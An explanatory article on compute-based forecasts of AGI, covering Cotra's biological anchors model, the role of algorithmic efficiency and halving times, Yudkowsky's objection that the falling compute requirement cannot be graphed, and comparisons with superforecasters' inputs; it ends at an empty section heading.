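# Algorithmic efficiency and compute-based forecasts of AGI

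## How a compute-based forecast produces a date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. A compute-based forecast of AGI estimates the year when a developer will be able to buy enough computing power to train such a system in a single run. Cheaper chips and larger budgets increase the computing power that developers can buy, while better algorithms reduce the amount they need. The best-known such forecast is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Its treatment of algorithms has been in dispute since December 2021, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, objected that nobody can graph the decline in the computing power needed.

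### Training compute and its units

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs the network on an example, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the next attempt is closer. It repeats this millions or billions of times. Karnofsky explains for lay readers in *Forecasting transformative AI* that training takes more computation when the network is larger or its task is longer.

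Researchers measure a system's training compute in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations in its training run. Each operation is roughly a single addition or multiplication. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Forecasters compare such large numbers in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A run of 10^29 FLOP would be six orders of magnitude, or a million times, larger than GPT-3's.

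A count of operations leaves out how well the algorithms use them. Two training runs of equal size can produce systems of very different ability if one team has a better network design or training method. Physical compute in the largest AI experiments grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated that better algorithms multiplied this growth by 25, so "effective" training compute grew 7.5 million-fold.

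Tom Davidson's later model for Open Philanthropy defines effective compute as physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software, measured against a base year. In his example, one FLOP used with 2025 software may be equivalent to ten FLOP used with 2020 software. A forecaster can therefore account for better algorithms by either dividing the compute requirement by ten or multiplying the compute supply by ten to get the same date.

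### The 2020 report in outline

Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. (Her critics mostly say AGI, but the calculation is the same.) She first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, by combining six "anchors", biological quantities such as the computation done by a brain, into one probability distribution. To estimate when somebody could afford that much compute, she multiplied the FLOP that a dollar buys by the dollars a developer might spend, and reduced the compute required over time to account for better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarises the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median earlier, to 2040.

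Two of the anchors are based directly on computation in nature. The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that does about 10^15 FLOP per second for the roughly 10^9 seconds of growing up, or about 10^24 FLOP in total. Cotra centred her estimate about 1,000 times higher because human designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10^21 animals alive at any moment by 10^4 FLOP per second each, the rate for a small worm's nervous system, and by 10^16 seconds, which gives 10^41 FLOP.

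The three neural-network anchors take a longer route, and they carry most of the weight. They start from the speed of the brain, raised by a factor of ten because the designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than biology, so that the model does 10^16 FLOP per subjective second (the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second). A network of that speed built on familiar lines would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Cotra then wrote the training requirement as a product:

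training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

Here F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K·P^α is the number of training examples, where α is about 0.8, based on how data needs had grown in existing models. H is the "effective horizon", which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a gambler, who learns the result of a slot machine in a second, and a company founder, who learns the result perhaps after ten years.

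With the other factors filled in, the requirement is about H × 10^30 FLOP. The horizon length H was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She considered values from one subjective second to 10^9 subjective seconds, about 32 years, and divided that range into three. The remaining anchor, the genome anchor, assumes long horizons and a model that computes as fast as the brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

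| Anchor | Basis | Typical requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain up to adulthood, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 1 to 10^3 seconds | 10^31 to 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain speed, parameters as in the genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 10^3 to 10^6 seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
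| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 10^6 to 10^9 seconds | 10^37 to 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Requirement above every anchor | not estimated | 10% |

Each weight is Cotra's subjective probability that its anchor describes the smallest sufficient amount of compute. She also ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27, because some company would probably have trained a transformative model already if so little compute were enough. For the last row, she assumed no transformative AI this century.

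The other half of the forecast, estimating when the training run becomes affordable, is much simpler. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Karnofsky estimated that training a model ten times the size of a human brain, on tasks that take days to months of thought, would cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than the wealth of the world. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, Cotra assumed that the price of compute halves about every 2.5 years and that spending on the largest run doubles every two years after 2025. She set 2025 spending at one billion dollars and capped later spending at 1% of the largest economy's output. She also assumed that the required compute halves every two to three years, a figure she got by lengthening the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown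 had measured on image classifiers.

The forecaster then calculates a probability for each year. For 2040, the forecaster multiplies the compute that the largest budget of that year can buy by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020. The share of the 2020 distribution that lies below the result is the probability that somebody can afford the training run by 2040. The median date is the year in which this probability passes one half.

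### Where the two lines cross

With a single requirement in place of a distribution, the whole method fits into two formulas. Let t be the number of years from the start. Required compute begins at R0 and halves every h years:

R(t) = R0 · 2^(−t/h)

Available compute begins at A0 and grows by a factor g each year:

A(t) = A0 · g^t

On a logarithmic scale both are straight lines, one falling and one rising. Let G be the initial gap in orders of magnitude, so that G = log10(R0/A0). Each year the growth of available compute closes log10 g of this gap, and better algorithms close another 0.301/h, because 0.301 is the logarithm of two. The lines meet after

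T = G / (log10 g + 0.301/h) years.

Suppose AGI requires a million times more compute than today's largest training run (G = 6 orders of magnitude) and available compute triples every year (g = 3). If algorithms don't improve, available compute reaches the requirement in 12.6 years. If required compute halves every 2.5 years, the gap shrinks by 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60 orders of magnitude per year and closes in about 10 years. If it halves every 8 months, the gap shrinks by 0.48 + 0.45 = 0.93 orders of magnitude per year and closes in about 6.5 years.

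Some authors report halving times and others yearly factors. A halving time of h years equals a yearly gain of 2^(1/h), so a shorter halving time means a larger factor. Three values matter for the later argument:

| Halving time of required compute | Yearly gain in efficiency | Orders of magnitude per year | Crossing time for G = 6, g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 years | 1.3x | 0.12 | 10.1 years |
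| 16 months | 1.7x | 0.23 | 8.5 years |
| 8 months | 2.8x | 0.45 | 6.5 years |

The fastest of these rates gives a date less than four years earlier than the slowest, because with g = 3 the growth of available compute supplies at least half of the six orders of magnitude in every row. The halving time matters more when compute grows more slowly. Cotra's assumptions about prices and spending imply that available compute grows by about 1.9x a year after 2025. At that pace, the six orders of magnitude take about 15 years with a halving time of 2.5 years and about 8 years with a halving time of 8 months.

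Cotra's central numbers give a rough check on the formula. The medium-horizon anchor is the natural one to use, since she puts 35% of her weight on anchors that require less compute and 35% on anchors that require more or on no anchor at all. In 2025, one billion dollars buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP, at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. By then, two halvings have reduced the requirement from 3 × 10^34 FLOP to about 7.5 × 10^33. The remaining gap of 7.3 orders of magnitude closes at 0.39 a year, so affordable compute reaches the requirement around 2044. Cotra's median is eight years later, partly because she put ceilings on all three trends, and her curves flatten as they approach them.

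Those ceilings bear on the first of two assumptions in the formula that critics dispute, which is that g and h are constant. Prices, budgets and algorithms may not keep changing at the same pace for decades. The rate at which algorithms improve might also depend on how fast compute grows, in which case a forecaster could not change one term in the denominator without changing the other.

The other assumption is that R0 is known. At Cotra's rates, an error of one order of magnitude in R0 shifts the date by about two and a half years. Her anchors run from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, a range that shifts the date by more than thirty years. Later forecasts have tried to improve the estimate of R0. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* bounds the requirement with scaling laws, the measured relations between a model's compute and its performance, instead of comparisons with the brain. It keeps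 the same structure of investment, hardware prices, algorithmic progress and a compute requirement.

The forecast also assumes that R0 has a finite value. In his model for Open Philanthropy, Davidson explicitly assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, given a few years to experiment with it, and that algorithmic progress only reduces that amount. If AGI instead depends on an idea that nobody had in 2020, and no amount of compute could have replaced that idea, then R0 has no finite value and the falling line of compute requirements has no starting point.

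## The objection that nobody can graph the falling requirement

The objection comes from Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a long dialogue in which he argues with an imagined version of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who published a forecast of this kind in 1988, and with a character who represents Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky wrote every line, so the Open Philanthropy character's answers are only his guesses at what Cotra and her colleagues would say.

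### One graph and two unknown functions

Yudkowsky makes the date of AGI depend on three things: the computing power available in each year, how much researchers know by then about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power AGI takes at any given level of knowledge. Write A(t) for available compute, K(t) for the state of knowledge, and R(K) for the compute that AGI requires at that state. Somebody can then build AGI from the first year in which

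A(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Forecasters can extrapolate A(t), the computing power available, because it has grown steadily for decades. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can graph K(t), the state of knowledge, because the obvious measures, such as the number of papers published, are silly. He says nobody can graph R(K), the computing power required at a given level of knowledge, either, and that not knowing any one of the three is enough to ruin the forecast date.

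Cotra's formula has no separate term for knowledge. It treats R(K(t)) as a single curve that starts at R0 and halves every h years. This shortcut is reasonable for a task that computers can already do. Hernandez and Brown, for example, measured the curve for image classifiers without measuring knowledge. Nobody could do the same for AGI in 2021, because there was no AGI to train. A forecaster had to take h from other tasks and R0 from an outside comparison, which for Cotra was biology.

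Yudkowsky is nevertheless sure that the requirement falls. Knowledge accumulates, and old methods remain available after somebody finds a more efficient one, so the compute needed by the most efficient known method can hardly go up. Researchers also have every incentive to reduce it. He thinks it can fall a long way because he doesn't regard the brain as a lower limit. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain must do its quick tasks in about a hundred consecutive steps and compensate with massive parallelism. A chip can run billions of steps in sequence, and a fast serial machine can imitate a slower parallel one, though the reverse often fails.

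His other evidence for the brain's inefficiency is weaker. He estimates that the brain uses about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy for its computation. A commenter answered that fast, reliable computation needs more energy than the usual minimum, and that cells copy DNA close to the physical limit. Another pointed out that energy efficiency doesn't determine how many operations a mind needs, which is the quantity in dispute.

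None of this shows how fast the compute requirement falls. Yudkowsky says that in 2006 one could predict that a method needing less compute than re-running evolution would turn up. Only a handful of neural-network researchers could have named gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters by which current networks learn, as that method.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with a joke law that the minimum IQ required to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Suppose the law is true, and an analyst guesses that the minimum is now 200 and that the cleverest people alive have an IQ of 190. The ten-point gap would then close in 15 years. That answer is worthless because the 200 was a guess, and Yudkowsky says that trying a range of other guesses would not help. The analyst knows the exact rate of decline but not the starting level. In Cotra's formula the starting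 level is R0, so the objection applies to R0 and would be just as strong if her halving time were exactly right.

### The Moravec precedent

Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) started from the retina, the part of the brain whose computations were best understood. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* estimating that a computer would need 10^9 operations per second to match the retina's detection of edges and motion. He scaled this up by the number of neurons and got 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain. He then used a graph of past computing power to project when machines would reach that speed.

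In the dialogue, the imaginary Moravec concludes that strong AI should arrive around 2010 and says that even an error of three orders of magnitude would delay it by only ten years. Yudkowsky grants that the hardware forecast was excellent, but human-level AI didn't follow the hardware. He says that supercomputers reached the forecast speed in 2008, though by Moravec's own account several had passed it in the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech reached it with 1,100 linked Macintosh computers for about six million dollars.

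Several commenters denied that Moravec had forecast AGI for 2010. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped Cotra with her report, called the account uncharitable and probably a misreading. He quoted a sentence from *Mind Children* in which a $10 million supercomputer reaches the required speed before 2010, while a $1,000 personal computer takes until 2030. He took the surrounding text to mean that Moravec expected large effects between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. Other commenters cited a page where Moravec writes of human equivalence in 40 years, which means 2028, and a passage in which machines surpass people within half a century.

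Yudkowsky replied that in 1998 Moravec may have been updating his 1988 argument after ten more years without success. That fits Moravec's (1998) expectation, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, that cheap machines would have the hardware in the 2020s, but it doesn't explain the passages from the 1988 book. Three years after that book, Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, expected a decade of faster computers to produce robots with the senses and movement of a reptile. That would be an odd expectation for someone who thought human-level machines would arrive around 2010. The texts support Christiano's reading, on which the precedent isn't a failed forecast of AGI.

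The precedent still holds in one respect, because machines as fast as Moravec's estimate of a brain existed in the 2000s and nobody knew how to turn one into a human-level mind. The Open Philanthropy character explains this by saying that Moravec counted the compute to run a brain but forgot the compute to train one. Yudkowsky answers that this is obvious only in hindsight. In 1988, chess programs searched through possible moves and needed no large training stage, and neural networks with more than a few layers didn't work. A later change of method made training compute the quantity that matters, and he expects another change to make Cotra's quantities just as irrelevant as Moravec's.

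### The comparison with 20 watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI must also use 20 watts, or that it would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with that much power. Yudkowsky argues that inferring an AGI's computation from a brain's is the same mistake. People see the mistake with energy because they know how differently neurons and transistors use it. They know much less about how a brain uses computation and nothing about how the first AGI will, and he thinks the comparison seems plausible only because of that ignorance.

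Karnofsky answers, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that computation has a track record that power use lacks. He would take a forecast based on power use seriously if AI performance rose systematically with power use, if machines were just coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's consumption, if insect-like abilities had appeared at about an insect's consumption, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation broadly meets these conditions and power use doesn't.

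This is a good reason to treat the two resources differently. It makes the brain's computation a plausible guide to the rough scale of the problem, but it doesn't provide a conversion rate between a brain's operations and a computer's. Cotra set that rate by judgement when she allowed a factor of ten for the inefficiency of 2020 designs. An error in it would change R0 but not the halving time.

### A different route

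When the Open Philanthropy character points out that the model already includes algorithmic progress, with compute requirements that halve every two to three years, Yudkowsky replies that this is the wrong kind of progress. Cotra's central case involves a network of 3 × 10^14 parameters and about 10^13 rounds of adjustment, and her halving time describes how the compute needed for that same procedure falls. Yudkowsky expects that, at least if AGI arrives as late as 2040, its builders will get there "via some route that you don't know how to take" and will use their computing power differently.

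Yudkowsky's evidence is the history of the field. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the output of 107 separate models. Its designers combined models rather than training one large network because wider networks of the time gained little and deeper ones failed. There was no standard way to turn more computing power into better results. A forecaster who had extrapolated the computing power needed for such combinations would have followed a quantity that soon stopped mattering. As a possible future change, Yudkowsky mentioned "mixture of experts", a technique that trains a large model as a set of smaller parts. He doubted that it would go far, but he thought that even such a modest change within deep learning would upset the calculation if it reduced the required computing power by more than a halving every two years would.

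The same history is also awkward for Yudkowsky. He acknowledges that deep learning uses far more computation than the methods it replaced, while requiring less labour and knowledge from programmers. A change of method can therefore show that a task needs more compute than forecasters expected, as it did with Moravec's figure.

Karnofsky (*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, 2021) also doubted the timetable. Deep learning had by then produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and neural networks had been among the leading candidates for most of the field's history. Methods probably changed more often before 2012 because progress was slower. He thought dramatically new approaches were quite possible, but found it odd to expect confidently that one would dominate by 2040.

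### The charge of a tuned halving time

Yudkowsky first responds to the two-to-three-year figure with sarcasm, saying he had wondered which "tunable underdetermined parameters" allowed the report to arrive at thirty years. He is referring to Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's half-serious generalisation that every AI forecast puts strong AI thirty years after the forecast is made. The 2020 report gave a median of about 2050.

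The law describes past forecasts only loosely. Astral Codex Ten reports that the commenter Matthew Barnett tested it on a collection of predictions from the research group AI Impacts. A regression line through all of them implied that a forecast made in 2020 would be for more than 30 years ahead. After Barnett discarded predictions beyond 2100, the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Karnofsky adds that his median was 40 years away, and that several people who had used the same report arrived at 15 years or less.

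Adjusting the halving time would also be a poor way to get a particular date, because it changes the forecast little. In the simple crossing formula, with Cotra's medium-horizon anchor and her assumptions about prices and spending, a halving time of two years gives 2042 and one of three years gives 2045. Someone steering the model towards a respectable-sounding date could have moved the forecast much further by changing the weights on the anchors, whose dates lie decades apart. Yudkowsky offers no evidence that Cotra chose any number with the result in mind, but he is right that she set the halving time by judgement and that a forecaster could have defended a different one. The commenter Adam Shimi, who otherwise defended the post, thought its main arguments would stand without Platt's law.

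### Uninformative or too late

Yudkowsky says both that Cotra's calculation is no guide to the date of AGI and that its date is predictably too late. His Open Philanthropy character objects that he can't claim both. If Cotra's route would work with roughly the compute she estimates, her forecast is a soft upper bound, a date by which somebody will probably have built AGI by her route or one that needs less compute, and new inventions will tend to make it too late. (Karnofsky defends the report this way.) If the route might fail or need far more compute, the forecast isn't an upper bound, and nobody can say in which direction it errs. Yudkowsky had rejected the bound because he suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

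He concedes that the objection has "some justice" and splits his claim in two. The first is now that the biological estimate, on its own terms, reveals very little about when AGI will arrive. The second is that his own view of AI makes Cotra's dates look too late. He declines to name a median year, though he admits that his behaviour implies one well before 2050. The objection to graphs no longer supports the second claim, and the Moravec story as he tells it suggests the opposite, since the imaginary Moravec expected AI too early.

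He does sketch an argument that the dates are too late, for readers who insist on biological comparisons. With the knowledge of 1960 and an unlimited computer, the way to get AGI with the least computation might have been to let programs compete and evolve, using as much computation as evolution did. He uses a figure of 10^43 operations for this, while Cotra uses 10^41. By 2021, gradient descent had cut that requirement by about ten orders of magnitude. He expects further discoveries to keep moving it towards the computation of a single brain, at the low end of the scale.

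Ten orders of magnitude are about 33 halvings. Spread evenly over the six decades from 1960, they give a halving time of 1.8 years, only slightly shorter than Cotra's. Using this halving time in the simple formula moves the central date from 2044 to about 2041. So Yudkowsky's picture, taken as a trend, supports a forecast similar to the one he attacks. He would object to taking it as a trend, since he warns against estimating future shifts by eye and calls the picture a "clever argument" for people committed to a mistake. His preferred reference point is an imaginary textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995.

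Yudkowsky still holds that the dates were too late. In December 2025 he published *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, which invited readers to check his account of Open Philanthropy and much of the effective altruism movement. He believed that they had reached bad timelines through invalid reasoning, and that those timelines had controlled funding.

### Three readings of the objection

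Even sympathetic readers disagreed about what the post implies for the halving time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, thought 2.5 years was too slow if you count the important ideas that arrive about once a decade. Shimi took Yudkowsky to mean that 2.5 years is too fast for most periods and that the gains come in a rush after a change of method. The post can be read as making at least three different claims, each of which needs different evidence.

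The mildest version of the objection is that required compute falls faster than Cotra assumed. Researchers can test this by training systems to the same ability with the methods of successive years and comparing the compute used, preferably on broad tasks such as language instead of image classification alone. If the halving time is shorter than Cotra assumed, the forecaster changes that number and keeps the method.

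A stronger claim is that the requirement falls in jumps when methods change. An average halving time could then be accurate over fifty years and still give a useless date, because the date would depend on when the next jump came. In Cotra's central case, the gap in 2025 is 7.3 orders of magnitude, and one more jump as large as the one from evolution to gradient descent would close it. A long record of efficiency gains would show whether a few inventions account for most of the total. It would also help to know whether older methods could match newer results with more compute. Yudkowsky proposes tests of this kind on past AI systems.

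Most of the post, including the 20 watts and the joke about IQ, makes the more radical argument that nobody knows how much compute AGI requires at any level of knowledge. Even good efficiency measurements can't settle this, because they show how fast a requirement falls but not where AGI's requirement began. That would take evidence connecting amounts of compute with general ability. Yudkowsky suggests one test when he says that anyone with a sound model of AGI's timing should also be able to make bold predictions about nearer years. If a method repeatedly predicted from compute alone what the next systems could do, its forecasts about later systems would deserve some weight. His Open Philanthropy character replies that a forecast as wide as Cotra's isn't meant to be very precise and shouldn't have to pass such a test.

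Kokotajlo and Shimi argued over this point in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Kokotajlo thought the framework could accommodate the objection. He set aside the six anchors, entered his own probabilities for how many orders of magnitude AGI would need, and used the model to convert them into dates. Shimi answered that those probabilities must rest on some evidence about what AGI requires, which Yudkowsky says nobody has. Yudkowsky accepts that anyone who plans for the future, including him, acts on some implicit probabilities. He objects that a median of 2050 looks calculated even though its most important input is a guess.

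## The halving times in the 2020 report

Cotra estimated how fast the compute requirement for transformative AI falls by taking halving times that other researchers had measured on narrower problems and lengthening them by judgement. She did not measure the rate herself or claim to. In her section on the subject, which Astral Codex Ten reprints, she wrote that of the four main parts of her model "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

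### Forty-four times less compute for the same accuracy

Her main source was the experiment by Hernandez and Brown, who measured progress by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They set that level with AlexNet, the neural network that started the wave of interest in deep learning in 2012. AlexNet labels photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of images, and the copy they trained had the right label in its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. They then trained later designs, mostly from open-source code, and recorded how much compute each one used to reach the same accuracy.

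Training compute is the product of the operations per image, the number of images in the collection, and the number of passes through it. AlexNet took 90 passes. EfficientNet-b0, a design from 2019, took four and did about half as much computation per image, so it needed 44 times less compute in total. A design could also improve on one factor while getting worse on another. GoogLeNet, an early successor to AlexNet, did 2.6 times as much computation per image but took 11 times fewer passes, so it needed 4.3 times less compute overall.

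A 44-fold saving is about five and a half halvings, or one every 16 months between 2012 and 2019 by Hernandez and Brown's estimate. The factor of 44 depends on some debatable choices. For instance, AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its training had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. The halving time is less sensitive to such choices, since a 30-fold saving over seven years still means a halving about every 17 months. A check at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a later network, also gave 17 months.

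Halving times were much shorter for other tasks. In machine translation, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, used 61 times less compute to match a system from three years earlier, which is a halving every six months. The compute needed to play Go at a fixed strength fell eightfold in about a year, and for the video game Dota 2 it fell fivefold in two months. Hernandez and Brown warned that the two game results came from single research groups over short periods and should be considered separately. The translation result is harder to dismiss, because language was already one of the areas attracting the most investment. Cotra nevertheless based her estimate mainly on the image classifiers.

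### Solvers, chess and Go

The same paper has a longer record from mixed-integer programming, which covers optimisation problems where some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send along each route. Companies regularly release new versions of the programs they sell for solving these problems, so a tester can run old and new versions on the same computer. On a set of 1,892 problems, the total time spent searching for the best solutions halved every 13 months from 1996 to 2017.

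This example probably overstates how fast algorithms typically improve. The test's designer was the chief executive of a company whose software it covered, and Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field where more progress had been measured over the period. However, the test stopped every search after 30,000 seconds, which understated the improvement by making the early, slow programs look better than they were.

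Cotra also used Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), whose fields include chess, Go and physics simulation. As Hernandez and Brown summarise it, better algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly through small, fairly steady improvements. Many of these figures rest on judgement. For chess, Grace estimated the rating gains to expect from faster hardware and credited software with the rest. She advised readers to treat the results as optimistic, partly because problems with good measures probably improve faster than others. AI Impacts adds that several kinds of machine learning had shown steeply diminishing gains in accuracy, though its summary covers nothing after 2013.

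Cotra did not examine Grace's paper in detail, because Grace wrote it largely before the deep learning boom and its results are hard to convert into a fall in required compute. She relied instead on Paul Christiano, who knew the results and thought they fitted a halving of required compute every 13 to 36 months. A rough calculation gives a somewhat slower range of 18 to 48 months, assuming that hardware efficiency doubles every 18 to 24 months and that Grace's percentages compare algorithmic and hardware progress on a logarithmic scale.

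### Reasons for a slower rate, and for a faster one

Cotra thought these rates would overstate progress towards a transformative model because they come from narrow tasks with a clear score, which large groups of researchers could improve directly. Researchers can't do that for a transformative model until someone has trained one. Until then, its compute requirement can fall only indirectly, when a technique that reduces the compute needed to train image classifiers or language models also works for the larger system.

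Her other reason was that such a model may need several partly independent abilities, such as vision, language and motor control. If these three take equal shares of the training compute, a discovery that halves the compute needed to learn language, without affecting the other two, lowers the total by only a sixth.

Hernandez and Brown partly agree. They note that most of the techniques behind the 44-fold gain aren't specific to images, but think these techniques might bring only small gains on certain reasoning tasks. But they also argue that their method misses some gains, because it measures only catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed for an ability that some system has already reached. AlexNet was more accurate than any earlier system, and the factor of 44 leaves out whatever compute it saved compared with enlarging the methods of 2011. They suggest that DQN, an early game-playing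 network, could easily have needed 1,000 times more compute than the later program AlphaGo to play Go as well. They think gains of this kind might add a factor of 100 or more to the progress they measured.

This omission matters for Cotra's forecast because no system has yet achieved transformative AI. Her reasons for a slower rate are plausible, but Hernandez and Brown's reason for a faster one is at least as relevant, and neither comes with a measurement of how much to adjust the rate. Cotra acknowledged that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would prefer shorter halving times.

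### Six rates and six ceilings

Cotra set a separate halving time for each anchor, along with a ceiling on how far algorithms could reduce the compute requirement by 2100. She reasoned that a requirement that is already low with 2020 algorithms has less room to fall. The last column below, calculated from her two numbers, gives the years needed to reach the ceiling if the requirement keeps halving at the initial rate.

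| Anchor | Halving time | Ceiling on total improvement | Years to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 23 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100-fold | 20 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 30 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 20 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 27 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 33 |

The average halving time is 2.4 years, weighted by the probabilities Cotra gave the anchors. The three anchors with a two-year halving time have more than half of the weight, and for those she lengthened Hernandez and Brown's 16 months by only 50%.

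The ceilings are a stronger assumption than the rates. Under the medium-horizon anchor, the requirement falls from 3 × 10^34 FLOP in 2020 to 3 × 10^31 in 2100 and then stops falling. That is still about 30 million times the 10^24 FLOP that Cotra estimates a brain performs while growing up. Yudkowsky, who doesn't accept even the brain as a lower limit, would reject this ceiling.

The evidence Cotra used gives little support for ceilings this low. Image classifiers gained 1.6 orders of magnitude in seven years, more than half of the three that the medium-horizon anchor allows over eighty years. Mixed-integer programming solvers halved their compute requirements every 13 months for 21 years, a gain of almost six orders of magnitude, which is more than she allowed under any anchor. A transformative model may well be harder to improve than a solver. But if a forecaster shortens the halving time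 and keeps the ceilings, the forecast changes less than the new rate suggests. With a halving every eight months, the medium-horizon requirement would reach its thousandfold limit in under seven years and then stop falling.

### What a year's requirement means

Nobody has trained a transformative model, so "the compute required in 2020" needs a definition. In a comment under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Cotra defined a year's requirement as the amount of compute with which a good team could train such a model within two to five years, if it started that year with unlimited money for compute.

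On this definition, the team can run experiments that nobody could afford in practice and improve on the algorithms published by 2020 as it goes. The starting requirement R0 therefore already accounts for whatever the team would invent in its first few years. The halving time describes how much less compute a team needs if it starts later. If the requirement halves every two years, a team that starts in 2030 needs 1/32 as much compute as one that started in 2020.

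The definition also gives a clear meaning to the curve that Yudkowsky said nobody could draw, which is the compute that AGI requires at each state of knowledge. The curve is still unobservable because no team has had unlimited compute. Hernandez and Brown instead measured the compute that finished designs needed to reach an accuracy AlexNet had already achieved. Using their rate for Cotra's curve assumes that the two compute requirements fall at similar speeds, or at speeds whose ratio the forecaster can guess.

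Cotra's halving times describe only incremental progress, by which she meant the repeated improvement of network designs and learning methods. She treated breakthroughs separately. A breakthrough, in her sense, makes it broadly feasible to train a transformative model when doing so was previously impossible or astronomically expensive. Breakthroughs matter most if the compute requirement lies above every anchor, a case to which she gave 10% probability.

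Cotra's two categories leave a gap. Suppose the medium-horizon anchor is right, so that training becomes affordable in the 2040s, and in 2030 somebody finds a method that needs a million times less compute. This improvement is far too large and sudden for a two-year halving time, and it exceeds the ceiling. It also isn't a breakthrough in Cotra's sense, because the task was already going to be feasible. The weight she put on the lower-compute anchors doesn't cover this case, since those anchors describe what would be enough for a team starting in 2020. Yudkowsky had this kind of change in mind when he wrote that AGI would come through a method nobody yet knows.

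### The superforecasters' inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Several questions resembled Cotra's inputs, and Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' median answers with Cotra's.

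| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time of required compute | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years (2024 to 2030) |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years (2024 to 2050) |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025, as revised in 2022 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of spending on that run | 2.5 years | 8.4 years (2024 to 2050) |

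Algorithmic progress is the only input on which the superforecasters expected faster change than Cotra did. The comparison is loose, because the tournament asked how much less compute it would take to match AlexNet on ImageNet. Their forecast of a 1.6-year halving time is more comparable to Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. It equals about 19 months, so they expected the old trend to slow a little. Some argued that researchers had turned from efficiency to building very large models, or that there might be a hard limit on how little compute a good classifier needs for training. Others replied that efficiency would matter more as large models ran short of compute.

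To make the two figures comparable, Hadshar estimated that Cotra had lengthened the measured halving times by a factor of about 1.7. Multiplying the superforecasters' 1.6 years by the same factor gives 2.7 years, well inside Cotra's range. This supports Cotra only weakly, because both forecasts start from progress on ImageNet and the adjustment is her own. In December 2022, two months after the forecasts closed, Epoch AI published an estimate of 0.75 years for the historical halving time.

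With the tournament's median inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090. Hadshar attributes most of the delay to slower growth in spending and a slower fall in prices. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates had overtaken the superforecasters' 2024 figures for both the price of compute and the largest training run. The superforecasters probably wouldn't have endorsed the model. It gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with their inputs, but their own median forecast was under 4% for a version defined as economic growth of more than 15% in a year.

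### Thin evidence and fixed values

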